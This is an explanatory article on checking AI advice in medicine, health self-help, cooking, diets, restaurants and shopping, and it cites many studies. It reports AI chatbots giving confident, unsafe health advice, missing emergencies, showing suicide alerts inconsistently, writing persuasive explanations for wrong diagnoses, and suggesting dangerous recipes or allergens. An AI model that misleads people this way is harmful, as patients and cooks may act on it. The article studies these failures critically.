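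If the scan shows a clot, she treats it but keeps the bruise in mind, because he may also have torn a muscle, and blood thinners could make it bleed more. If the scan is clear, she treats the injury and tells him to come back if the swelling grows or he becomes short of breath. If he can't have a scan until morning, she has to weigh the danger of an untreated clot overnight against the danger of bleeding, and she can reasonably take the model's suggestion into account.

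Finally, she records her reasons in a line or two: "Model suggested clot. Sudden onset and bruising favoured muscle tear. Ultrasound clear." *Augmentation or erosion?* cites advice from the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol that clinicians should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the system produced it. Neither "The AI said so" nor "I don't trust the AI" meets that standard. Such notes also let somebody count later how often she overrode the model and whether she or the model was right.

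If the model had also diagnosed a torn muscle, she would have been less likely to make the list, though she would still have needed to explain the prominent veins. A doctor can't do all this for every sore throat. It makes most sense when the AI's diagnosis differs from the doctor's, when an important finding doesn't fit the diagnosis, or when a mistake would be hard to undo.

There is a reason for each step, but there seems to be no trial of the whole procedure. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have at least tested whether prompts built into the process can help.

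### Whether working with AI weakens doctors' skills

A doctor can follow these steps only if she can still diagnose without the AI. Losing an ability by letting a machine do the work is called deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in an American survey worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The main evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

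The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI, such as a difference in patients or season, may have caused the fall. Rosenbluth mentions in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the tool arrived, so they may have been tired and paid less attention to each one. That could have led them to find fewer growths even if they hadn't lost any skill.

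A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The trial was planned in advance and followed doctors with different levels of experience. According to Life.hu, it covered 13 doctors and 5,013 procedures and found no significant change, for better or worse, in how the doctors did on their own. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival groups of researchers.

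The Norwegian trial has the better design and more examinations, but it has fewer doctors, so a few unusual ones can sway the result however many patients each of them sees. The two findings may not conflict, because the Polish interval includes a fall of only 2 points, which a study of 13 doctors could easily miss. On this evidence, AI may modestly weaken experienced doctors' skills, but nobody can say with confidence that it weakens them at all.

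*Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens* (Christensen, 2026) reports that Denmark's Council on Ethics has warned about the growing use of AI in health care. The article opens with the claim that doctors missed cancer after AI arrived. If this refers to the Polish study, it overstates the findings. The study measured how often doctors found growths, not how many cancers they missed, and it couldn't show that AI was the cause.

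If a doctor did lose this much skill, she probably wouldn't notice. After the tool arrived, the Polish doctors averaged about 34 examinations each without AI. At the old rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in about eight. A difference of two patients in three months could easily be chance. Detecting such a fall reliably in one doctor would take around 800 examinations before and 800 after, so a doctor's impression that her skills are intact is poor evidence that they are.

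Doctors also disagree about how much the loss would matter. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without harm. Few doctors today could examine a heart without a stethoscope, as their eighteenth-century predecessors did. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replied that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision, since its performance can change, sometimes for the worse, as the world around it changes. Ahmad's argument is stronger wherever a doctor is supposed to check the AI, because AI, unlike a stethoscope, proposes a diagnosis that the doctor must be able to reject.

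### Trainees and regular practice without AI

An experienced doctor who loses some skill may be able to recover it. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, worry more about trainees who never acquire the skill, a problem they call "never-skilling". They compare these trainees to the younger pilots whom a senior pilot called "children of the magenta line". Those pilots could follow the computer-generated line on their displays but lacked the skill and confidence to fly without it.

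Wrong advice also misleads beginners most easily. In the mammogram study, the least experienced readers had the largest drop in accuracy. Life.hu describes a study of 111 novice medical students in which misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, and the students' confidence didn't reliably indicate whether they were right. A trainee who doesn't recognize the AI's mistakes can't easily learn from them.

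Ong and colleagues therefore suggest that trainees should perhaps not use AI in clinical care until they have reached basic competence. This would protect their chance to learn, but hospitals would have to define competence and find a way to enforce the rule when trainees have chatbots on their phones. It might also deprive the least skilled doctors of help that could benefit their patients. Close supervision by a senior doctor would reduce that risk.

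Ong and colleagues propose that qualified doctors regularly practise a minimum amount without AI. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low, and European rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Hospitals could set a similar quota of unaided cases, which would also provide a baseline for spotting a decline in skill. Where AI has become routine, Ong and colleagues suggest unannounced "surprise breaks" from it. They note that Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests its human graders regularly, but that such testing is rare for qualified doctors.

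Aviation shows that such rules are workable, but not how much practice a doctor needs or whether practice would prevent a loss of skill. Researchers have yet to establish that such a loss occurs. Practising without AI can also lead doctors to miss adenomas. In one randomised trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. On those figures, for every 100 examinations a doctor performs alone to stay in practice, she would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients than she would with AI.

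When reading images or written cases, a doctor can record her own reading before looking at the AI's, so that she gets the practice and the patient still benefits from both. This is harder in colonoscopy, because she would have to examine the bowel twice. Recorded examinations and simulators could provide at least some of the practice without putting a patient at a disadvantage.

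## Using AI health advice as a patient

Suppose the man with the swollen calf had asked a chatbot about it before he saw a doctor. He might have typed that his leg had hurt since he ran for a bus, and left out last week's flight because he didn't know it mattered. The chatbot might have told him to rest a torn muscle. A doctor would have asked about recent travel, looked at the leg and, if she was still unsure, talked to a colleague. The chatbot's answer would have been based only on what he thought to mention, and he knows too little medicine to notice what was missing from it.

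The patient also has to decide only whether to wait, book an appointment or go to hospital, rather than establish what is wrong with him. Even if he knows the likely disease, he may not know which of these to do.

### What gets lost in the conversation

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches the person using it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 British adults to imagine being the patient. They randomly assigned some to consult one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told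 the rest to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

When the models got the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People without LLMs did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as people without them.

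In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

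At least as much was lost after the model had suggested the right condition. In about a third or more of the conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user's final answer didn't include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so users would have done almost as well by picking from the suggestions at random.

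The models were also inconsistent. Two people used very similar words to describe the headache, which pointed to bleeding around the brain. A model's advice to one was to seek emergency care, which was correct, but its advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers collected these answers in 2024, so the models are old. Somebody with a real headache may also describe it more carefully than somebody imagining one. Newer models may ask better questions, but tests with simulated patients are a poor way to find out. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with LLMs, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

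### Explanations that convince people either way

A patient who can't judge an AI's answer may try to judge the reasons given for it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this works. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer. They judged each photograph with and without an AI's prediction, which was right for ten and wrong for two. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, while others also got one of three kinds of explanation.

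| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| A heat map of the regions that influenced the model | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| An explanation written by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

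Overall, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, mainly because people deferred to a model that was usually right. They would have scored 83.3% by accepting every prediction. The LLM's explanations increased both the benefit of correct predictions and the harm of wrong ones. One explanation made a wrong prediction look well founded by describing a harmless mole as lopsided, which is a warning sign of melanoma. People found the explanations persuasive even when dermatologists had rated them poor.

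On these figures, an LLM's explanation raises average accuracy more than a bare prediction does, as long as the AI is wrong in fewer than about four cases in ten. A company that measured only average accuracy would therefore choose the explanation that misleads people most when the AI is wrong. (The overall differences between the four versions were small enough to be chance, but the extra harm from the LLM's explanation when the AI was wrong probably wasn't.)

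Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles. Accuracy on those rose by about 11 points, which may have spared people some needless worry, but accuracy on melanomas, a type of skin cancer, rose by only about one point.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph without a list of choices. The AI's prediction raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis from 11.5% to about 33%, and wrong predictions hardly affected them. In an MIT account, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. On average, their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with an LLM's explanation. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 21 points worse with the explanation to 4 points better,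 so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The physicians' resistance to wrong advice is limited evidence that expertise protects people, because they were right so rarely on their own that they had few right answers to lose. They also put the right disease first in only a third of cases, although the AI was right in about 79%, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice too. A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, is better evidence.

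The finding that people defer more when they see the AI's advice first also comes from this study. But the difference wasn't statistically clear among lay people, and the order had no detectable effect on final accuracy in either experiment.

### How often chatbots give bad health advice

In February 2025, researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic. An answer was problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead to ineffective treatment or harm. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. They sounded confident throughout and refused to answer only two of the 250 questions.

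These figures describe chatbots from early 2025. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which may have made bad answers look more common than they are. Question format also mattered, as open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

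Qazinform's *Before asking AI about your symptoms, read this guide* reports lower figures from a study of 888 answers to 222 patient questions. Between 5% and 13% of the answers from four chatbots contained unsafe advice that could lead to serious harm. These figures probably reflect ordinary use better, but they are still too high for a patient to accept an answer unchecked when the stakes are serious.

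### Whether they recognise an emergency

The most dangerous mistake is telling somebody to wait when they need help now. OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

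That figure comes from only 64 answers about a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In another test, with four textbook emergencies including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, the chatbot missed none in 128 answers. It seems to miss emergencies mainly when they aren't obvious yet. In one version of the asthma case, the chatbot pointed out an early sign that the patient's breathing was failing, but still advised waiting.

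Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the test didn't resemble a real conversation, because the chatbot had to pick one of four letters and couldn't ask questions. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the same four emergency cases to six other models. With the original wording, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of answers. When the message was written as a patient might write it, the figure was 50% if the models replied in their own words and 21% if they had to pick a letter.

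So the 52% figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. When the models answered in their own words, every mistake was advice to see a doctor the same day, which is much better than waiting two days. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if he had some further sign. But a patient who is struggling to breathe shouldn't be looking for an appointment, and conditional advice works only if he checks for the sign. People in the Oxford trial often didn't even mention the symptoms they had in front of them.

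Newer chatbots still sometimes recommend care that is not urgent enough. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test with questions about breathing and the lungs. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 made this mistake in 8% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These figures are rough because each chatbot gave only 50 answers to high-risk questions.

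Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health's suicide alerts were unreliable. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a crisis-line banner when a user was at risk. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 answers. When the researchers added normal blood test results to the same case, it appeared in none, although normal blood tests don't make a suicidal person any safer.

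### The case for asking a chatbot anyway

People who ask a chatbot about their health would often get no medical advice otherwise. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* arguing that patients turn to chatbots largely because they have trouble getting care. A chatbot costs little or nothing and is available at any hour. Qazinform cites surveys in which 32% of American adults and 43.7% of British adults had asked AI about their health in the previous year.

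The Oxford trial is only limited evidence against using a chatbot instead of a web search. People with LLMs were worse at naming a condition than the others, but they chose the right course of action about as often. The comparison is less favourable when the chatbot replaces a doctor. In another survey that Qazinform cites, 15% of British adults had used AI instead of contacting a health service. Of those who had asked a chatbot for health advice, 21% said that something it told them had discouraged them from seeking professional help, though some of them may not have needed it.

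Tools built for the purpose may do better than general chatbots. In a study by Cotte and colleagues, patients were less uncertain after using an AI symptom checker and used health services more appropriately (summarised in Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*).

A chatbot can also help a patient prepare for an appointment. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study of 98 patients in Boston who talked to Google's medical chatbot AMIE before an urgent visit to their doctor. AMIE took their history, suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor. Clinicians watched the conversations and never had to step in to protect a patient, though they found one invented statement and had to clarify something in five cases. With only 98 patients, a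 serious problem that occurs in as many as 3% of conversations might not have appeared. These patients were also all about to see a doctor, who could correct any mistakes.

Doctors make mistakes too, and patients sometimes catch them by using a chatbot. Bean and colleagues cite a newspaper report that ChatGPT explained a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. We can't tell from such stories how often this happens, because cases in which a chatbot suggests the wrong disease seldom make the news. Asking a chatbot is most useful when the patient can take its suggestion to a doctor who can test it.

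### What to do, step by step

1. Rule out an emergency before opening the chatbot. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health advise people to go straight to medical care for chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state such as confusion, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. The cases in these tests suggest adding signs of a stroke, a sudden and very severe headache, and an asthma attack that an inhaler doesn't relieve. People with type 1 diabetes should add unusual thirst with nausea. Anyone thinking of harming themselves should call a crisis line (988 in the United States) or go to an emergency department. No list covers everything, so if a symptom is quickly getting worse, treat it as urgent too.

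2. Write down what you would do if you had no chatbot. Zewe's article suggests that people form their own view before seeing the AI's. The skin study didn't find that this made anyone more accurate in the end, but it takes a minute and will show you whether the chatbot has talked you out of seeing a doctor.

3. Tell it everything that might matter, since missing information was a common problem in the Oxford trial. Include your age, when the symptoms began, how they have changed, other illnesses, medicines, and recent injuries or travel. Add any measurements you have. With examination and test results, ChatGPT Health's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, though this didn't help with emergencies. Leave out your name, address and identity numbers, as Qazinform advises, and other people's reassurances. In borderline cases, a comment from family or friends playing down the symptoms made ChatGPT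 Health more likely to change its advice, though the new advice was usually still acceptable.

4. Ask an open question, such as "How soon do I need to see someone, and what would make it more urgent?" Then ask what else it needs to know, and check for any warning signs it mentions.

5. Take advice to seek help more seriously than advice to wait. In the ChatGPT Health test, false alarms about minor problems mostly led to a routine appointment and never to the emergency department, so they cost far less than a missed emergency. Asking again is a weak check. If the second answer is more urgent, follow that one. But if both say you can wait, they may share the same mistake. When the asthma case contained only symptoms, ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 15 of 16 answers.

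6. Check important facts on the website of a recognised health organisation. Qazinform's guide recommends asking the chatbot for links and opening them. It is safer to find the page yourself, because none of the five chatbots in the 2025 audit produced a fully accurate list of references.

7. See a professional if the symptoms persist or worry you, whatever the chatbot's answer. Qazinform also advises discussing test results with a doctor and never starting, stopping or changing a prescribed medicine on a chatbot's advice alone.

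8. Tell the doctor that you used a chatbot, and bring the conversation. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a man who poisoned himself by replacing table salt with sodium bromide on ChatGPT's advice. His doctors couldn't see what it had told him, which made it harder to work out what had happened.

Orson Xu, who led the skin study, told Columbia DBMI that a patient should arrive with observations and questions, not a verdict. A short note would be enough for the man with the swollen calf: "Sudden pain while running two days ago. Bruise by the ankle, veins standing out. Twelve-hour flight last week. Chatbot suggested a torn muscle. Could it be a clot?"

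## Checking recipes, diets, restaurants and products

Most people who ask an AI what to cook, where to eat or what to buy have no professional to catch its mistakes. They usually don't need one, because the mistakes are minor and people soon notice them, as when a cake turns out dry or a restaurant is closed. Checking is worthwhile mainly when a mistake could hurt someone before anybody notices it, or when the purchase is expensive.

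### Mistakes a cook can taste and mistakes she can't

In 2022 the food site Tasty compared a chocolate cake recipe from GPT-3, an early LLM, with one from a professional food writer. Engrav (2024), in *AI can generate recipes that can be deadly*, reports that the AI's cake baked properly but lost a blind tasting because it was sweeter and drier. Food writers fix such faults by cooking a dish repeatedly. The family behind the blog The Woks of Life tests a recipe up to 40 times before publishing it. Nobody has tested a recipe that a chatbot has just made up, so the first person to cook it is the tester, which is only a minor problem when the recipe is for a cake.

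Tasting the food doesn't protect people from a recipe's dangerous mistakes. By the time a guest with a nut allergy tastes hazelnuts, they have already been exposed to them. Chicken can taste good and still carry live salmonella. Badly preserved vegetables can look, smell and taste normal but contain the toxin that causes botulism, which can paralyse and kill.

The best-known dangerous AI recipe is a poor example of these risks. In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket offered a bot that suggested recipes for customers' leftovers. When somebody entered water, bleach and ammonia, it produced an "aromatic water mix" that would have given off poisonous gas. The user was plainly testing the bot, and anyone who read the ingredients could see the problem. Developers can also block such combinations, and the maker of the recipe tool DishGen told Engrav he had done so. But a filter for poisons won't stop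 a recipe with almond milk from reaching someone who can't eat nuts, because almond milk is harmless to most people.

Cooks may also be suspicious of the wrong recipes. *Would you trust an AI chef?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 201 British adults read identical recipes labelled as coming from either a cookbook or an AI. The label made no difference to their trust in a classic lasagne, but they trusted a version with tomato jam and bacon less when it was attributed to an AI. That is sensible if they are worried about an odd taste, but the classic recipe can just as easily include an allergen or too short a cooking time.

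### Allergens and calories in AI diets

In *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, Niszczota and Rybicka (2023) had ChatGPT write 56 diets for imaginary people with food allergies. The diets were generally accurate, but four included something the person was allergic to, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition Research* (Sosa-Holwerda, Park and colleagues, 2024). *Large language models in clinical nutrition* mentions almond milk in a nut-free diet as one of the errors.

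Four in 56 is 7%, though with so few diets the true rate could be from about 3% to 17%. At 7%, someone who followed ten such diets would have a roughly even chance of being given the allergen at least once. Today's models probably do better than the ChatGPT of early 2023, but even a much lower error rate would justify reading the labels, as it did for the nut-free dessert.

Cooks need to know what goes into a dish before they can check the labels. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* tested meal plans for people with kidney failure, who must follow a strict diet. Depending on the model, between 20% and 70% of the answers named a mixed dish without properly describing what was in it, such as "Spanish flan" with no ingredients. Errors were about twice as common when the patient asked for a particular cuisine. Anyone with an allergy should therefore get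 the full recipe before judging whether a dish is safe.

AI recommendations for specific products can also be wrong. In *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling*, researchers asked GPT-4 for products that people with skin allergies could use. Some suggestions were invalid, and some contained substances closely enough related to the allergen to cause a reaction. The researchers recommend checking an established allergen database and the current label, which makes sense for food too, because manufacturers change their recipes.

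The totals in a whole diet can also be wrong. In *Auditing Nutritional and Behavioral Risk in Large Language Model–Generated Dietary Recommendations*, Liu, Tao and Tu (2026) had GPT-5 write 2,464 three-day meal plans for 11 kinds of people with seven different goals, and gave the same requests to four other models. They compared the energy and nutrients stated in each plan with international guidelines, and looked for risky language such as "detox" and "cheat day". Most of GPT-5's plans were fine. Its plans averaged 0.008 on a risk scale from 0 to 1, and the worst scored 0.117.

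The plans were worse than average for some people with special needs. Guidelines recommend at least 2,200 calories a day for the pregnant women in the study, who were in their second trimester. About 26% of GPT-5's plans for them fell short, as did between 54% and 84% of the other models' plans. Pregnant women were the highest-risk group for every model except GPT-5, whose highest-risk group was people with type 2 diabetes.

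Those figures rely on the calorie totals stated in the plans. When Liu and colleagues added up the listed foods in a sample of 23 plans, the stated total was within 10% of the true total in only 13. One of the weaker models, Qwen3-32B, typically overstated the calories by 42%. With that error, a pregnant woman following a plan labelled as 2,200 calories would get about 1,550. The risk scale also leaves out vitamins and minerals, and the researchers haven't compared it with dietitians' judgements, so a low score doesn't show that a plan is safe.

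Teenagers may be at risk for the same reason. HealthDay's *For teens, AI dietary recommendations deviate from dietitian plans* (2026) describes a study in which five AI models wrote 60 three-day diet plans for four imaginary adolescents. The plans tended to provide too few calories. Oman Observer's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* reports a shortfall of about 700 calories a day compared with a dietitian's plan, in what appears to be the same study. A teenager trying to lose weight might take early weight loss as proof that such a diet works.

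Other research is more favorable to AI. *The integration of artificial intelligence-generated diets into the field of dietetics* (2025) found only minor differences between AI diets and dietitians' diets. Hruška, Jílková and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Nutritional Counseling*, found that most models had improved since 2025, though tailoring advice to the person was still their weakest area and their advice tended to assume a Western diet. These results and the more worrying ones could both be true if chatbots give good general advice and make most of their serious mistakes with people who need something different.

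A slightly unbalanced menu for a week hardly matters for a healthy adult. Anyone who plans to follow a diet for months should add up at least one day's calories using food labels or a government food database, ignoring the chatbot's total. People who are pregnant, still growing or managing an illness should show the plan to a dietitian. One dietitian told the Oman Observer about a patient who, after many conversations with ChatGPT, ate only papaya, spinach, chicken and eggs for months to relieve bloating. She lost a worrying amount of weight and some of her hair.

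### Checking one recipe line by line

Suppose the cook asks a chatbot for a nut-free main course for the guest with the allergy and a way to store leftover garlic. The recipe below is invented.

| Line in the recipe | What could be wrong | What the cook should do |
|---|---|---|
| "150 g of green pesto" | Pesto is a mixture, and many jars contain cashews or other nuts. | Read the label on the jar she will actually use, including any warning about traces. If there is no label, leave it out. |
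| "100 ml of plant-based milk" | Almond milk fits this description. | Choose a carton and read its label. |
| "Fry four chicken thighs for five minutes on each side" | The right time depends on how thick the thighs are and how hot the pan is. | Find the safe internal temperature for poultry in a national food safety agency's table, then put a thermometer into the thickest part of the meat, away from the bone. |
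| "Season with a teaspoon of salt" | It may be too much. | Add less, taste the cooked sauce and add more if it needs it. |
| "Cover the spare garlic with olive oil and keep it in a cupboard for a month" | Garlic under oil at room temperature gives the bacteria that cause botulism the airless conditions they need. | Don't do it. Freeze the garlic instead. |

Someone using an AI's recipe to cook for a guest with a nut allergy should read the ingredients first, because she can't use the recipe if it needs a nut she can't replace. She also has to check any replacement for nuts. Even a nut-free recipe can be unsafe if she uses a board on which she chopped walnuts that morning. She should ask the guest exactly which foods he avoids, because some people with nut allergies can eat pine nuts and others can't.

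The thermometer is a better check than comparing the chatbot's cooking time with another recipe's, because the two recipes may both be written for thinner pieces of chicken than the ones in her pan. The official table gives the temperature the middle of the meat has to reach, not the oven setting, and some tables also specify how long the meat has to stay at that temperature.

Preserving food needs a stricter rule because cooks have no simple way to test whether a finished jar is safe. They should use only recipes that a food safety agency or similar body has tested, and follow them exactly. If a chatbot changes a tested recipe, for example by using less vinegar or a bigger jar, the testing no longer applies.

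None of this makes the meal healthy. *LLM-based healthiness?* (2026) found that AI-generated recipes were moderately healthy but often fell short of stricter standards for fibre and saturated fat. Desserts and snacks were the worst.

### Restaurants that have closed and restaurants that never come up

To find out which places AI systems leave out, Pitenin needed a list of all the places they could have suggested. He searched Google's listings for every café, restaurant and bar in Canggu and Ubud, two tourist areas of Bali, and found 4,776. He then wrote 96 questions from the point of view of eight kinds of customer, such as a remote worker who wanted good wifi or a couple planning a date. Over seven days, he repeatedly asked these questions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search, and collected 2,208 answers.

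Those answers mentioned venues 12,439 times. Only ten mentions (0.08%) were of a place the AI had probably invented, and all ten used the same name. The error rate for the friends' dinner came from the 93 mentions (0.75%) of permanently closed venues, which referred to just 14 places.

More strikingly, 85.6% of the venues never appeared in any system's recommendations, nor did 72.6% of those with at least 50 Google ratings. Having only a few thousand answers for such a large market doesn't fully explain this. The systems made 9,791 recommendations, which would have missed only about 13% of the venues if spread at random.

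Venues with a website had nearly twice the odds of being recommended. The odds were also higher for venues that had more reviews, listed their prices and appeared more often elsewhere on the web. Star ratings made no detectable difference to whether a venue was recommended, although among those that were, venues with better ratings were somewhat more likely to come first. Pitenin can't show that building a website would get a restaurant recommended, because well-run restaurants may be more likely to have one. But the results suggest that diners shouldn't take a restaurant's absence from the list as a sign that its food is bad.

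It is harder to judge whether 85.6% is a bad result. A guidebook also leaves out most restaurants, and the audit didn't compare the AI systems with guidebooks, maps or friends.

When a dinner is worth checking, a diner can do the following in a few minutes:

1. Find the place on a map and make sure that the name and address match.
2. Look for a review or photograph from the last few weeks. Hundreds of good reviews from two years ago don't show that it is still open.
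3. Telephone to confirm tonight's hours.
4. If someone has an allergy, ask the staff whether the kitchen can cook for them safely. Neither the chatbot nor an old menu on a website can settle that.

### Why one study found so many more invented restaurants

A second study seems to contradict the first. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They repeated each request for 320 imaginary customers of different ages, incomes, sexes and places of residence. On average, 31.1% of the names didn't match any real restaurant in the area, almost 400 times the rate of invented names in Bali.

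Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as invented. Chen and colleagues counted a name if they couldn't match it to a nearby venue in a database from 2024. A real restaurant could fail that test because it was new, lay outside the search area or had a slightly different name in the database. Pitenin looked up each unmatched name on the web and called it invented only if there was good evidence. Before these checks, 19.7% of the mentions in his study had no match. The rates for the two newest models in the American study, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were not much higher, at 24.3% and 23.5%.

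The American study also counted each different name once. If a model suggested one famous restaurant 300 times and one doubtful name once, its rate of doubtful names would be 50%. Pitenin counted every mention, which would make the rate 0.3%. The models in the American study had to supply exactly ten names, even for a neighbourhood on which they had little information, while the systems in the Bali study could suggest any number.

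Web search may account for some of the rest, but probably not most of it. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna access to the web, the share of unmatched names fell clearly in only two of the five cities. Giving the models a list of 100 real venues to choose from cut the share to practically zero. An app that chooses only from an up-to-date list of restaurants should therefore be much less likely to invent one.

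A diner should expect fewer than 31.1% of the restaurants an AI mentions to be invented, because that figure includes real restaurants. The share may be higher than 0.08%, since 12.1% of the mentions in Bali remained unresolved after the investigation. Chen and colleagues repeated their matching with listings from 2026 and found that the neighbourhoods with high and low rates were the same as before. But that would be true even if every neighbourhood's rate had fallen by half, so it doesn't show that 31.1% is right.

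The comparison between neighbourhoods is more useful. Unmatched names were more common where restaurants had fewer visitors and online reviews, and where fewer residents had degrees. In New York, they were rarest in Manhattan and more common in several outlying areas. Part of this pattern may come from the database missing more real restaurants in places that few people write about. Still, checking a map is more worthwhile for an unfamiliar name in a quiet suburb than for one in a busy tourist district.

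### Shoppers who got the wrong answer

The best experiment on products is old but still instructive. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 Americans to imagine that they ran a delivery service and needed a large car. In each of five pairs of cars, they had to find the one with more cargo space for its length, with the back seats folded down. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on the language model GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the last pair because the model tended to get it wrong.

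| | LLM tool | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Right choice on the first four pairs | 95% | 92% |
| Right choice on the last pair | 47% | 93% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

The LLM halved the time without hurting accuracy, as long as its answers were right. On the last pair, it often gave one car's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomiest car look like the smallest. People who saw the wrong figure didn't ask about it again.

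The 47% who chose correctly hadn't caught the error either; their searches had returned the right answer. Among people who asked only one question about the last pair, most who got a wrong answer had pasted the instructions into the tool, while those who got a right answer had worded the question differently. So the result depended on how they happened to word the question, not on how carefully they read the reply. Afterwards, people who used the LLM tool rated it as reliable as others rated the search engine.

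In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. The tool, now built on GPT-3, highlighted a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the hard pair, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the other numbers were also highlighted in green. The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again.

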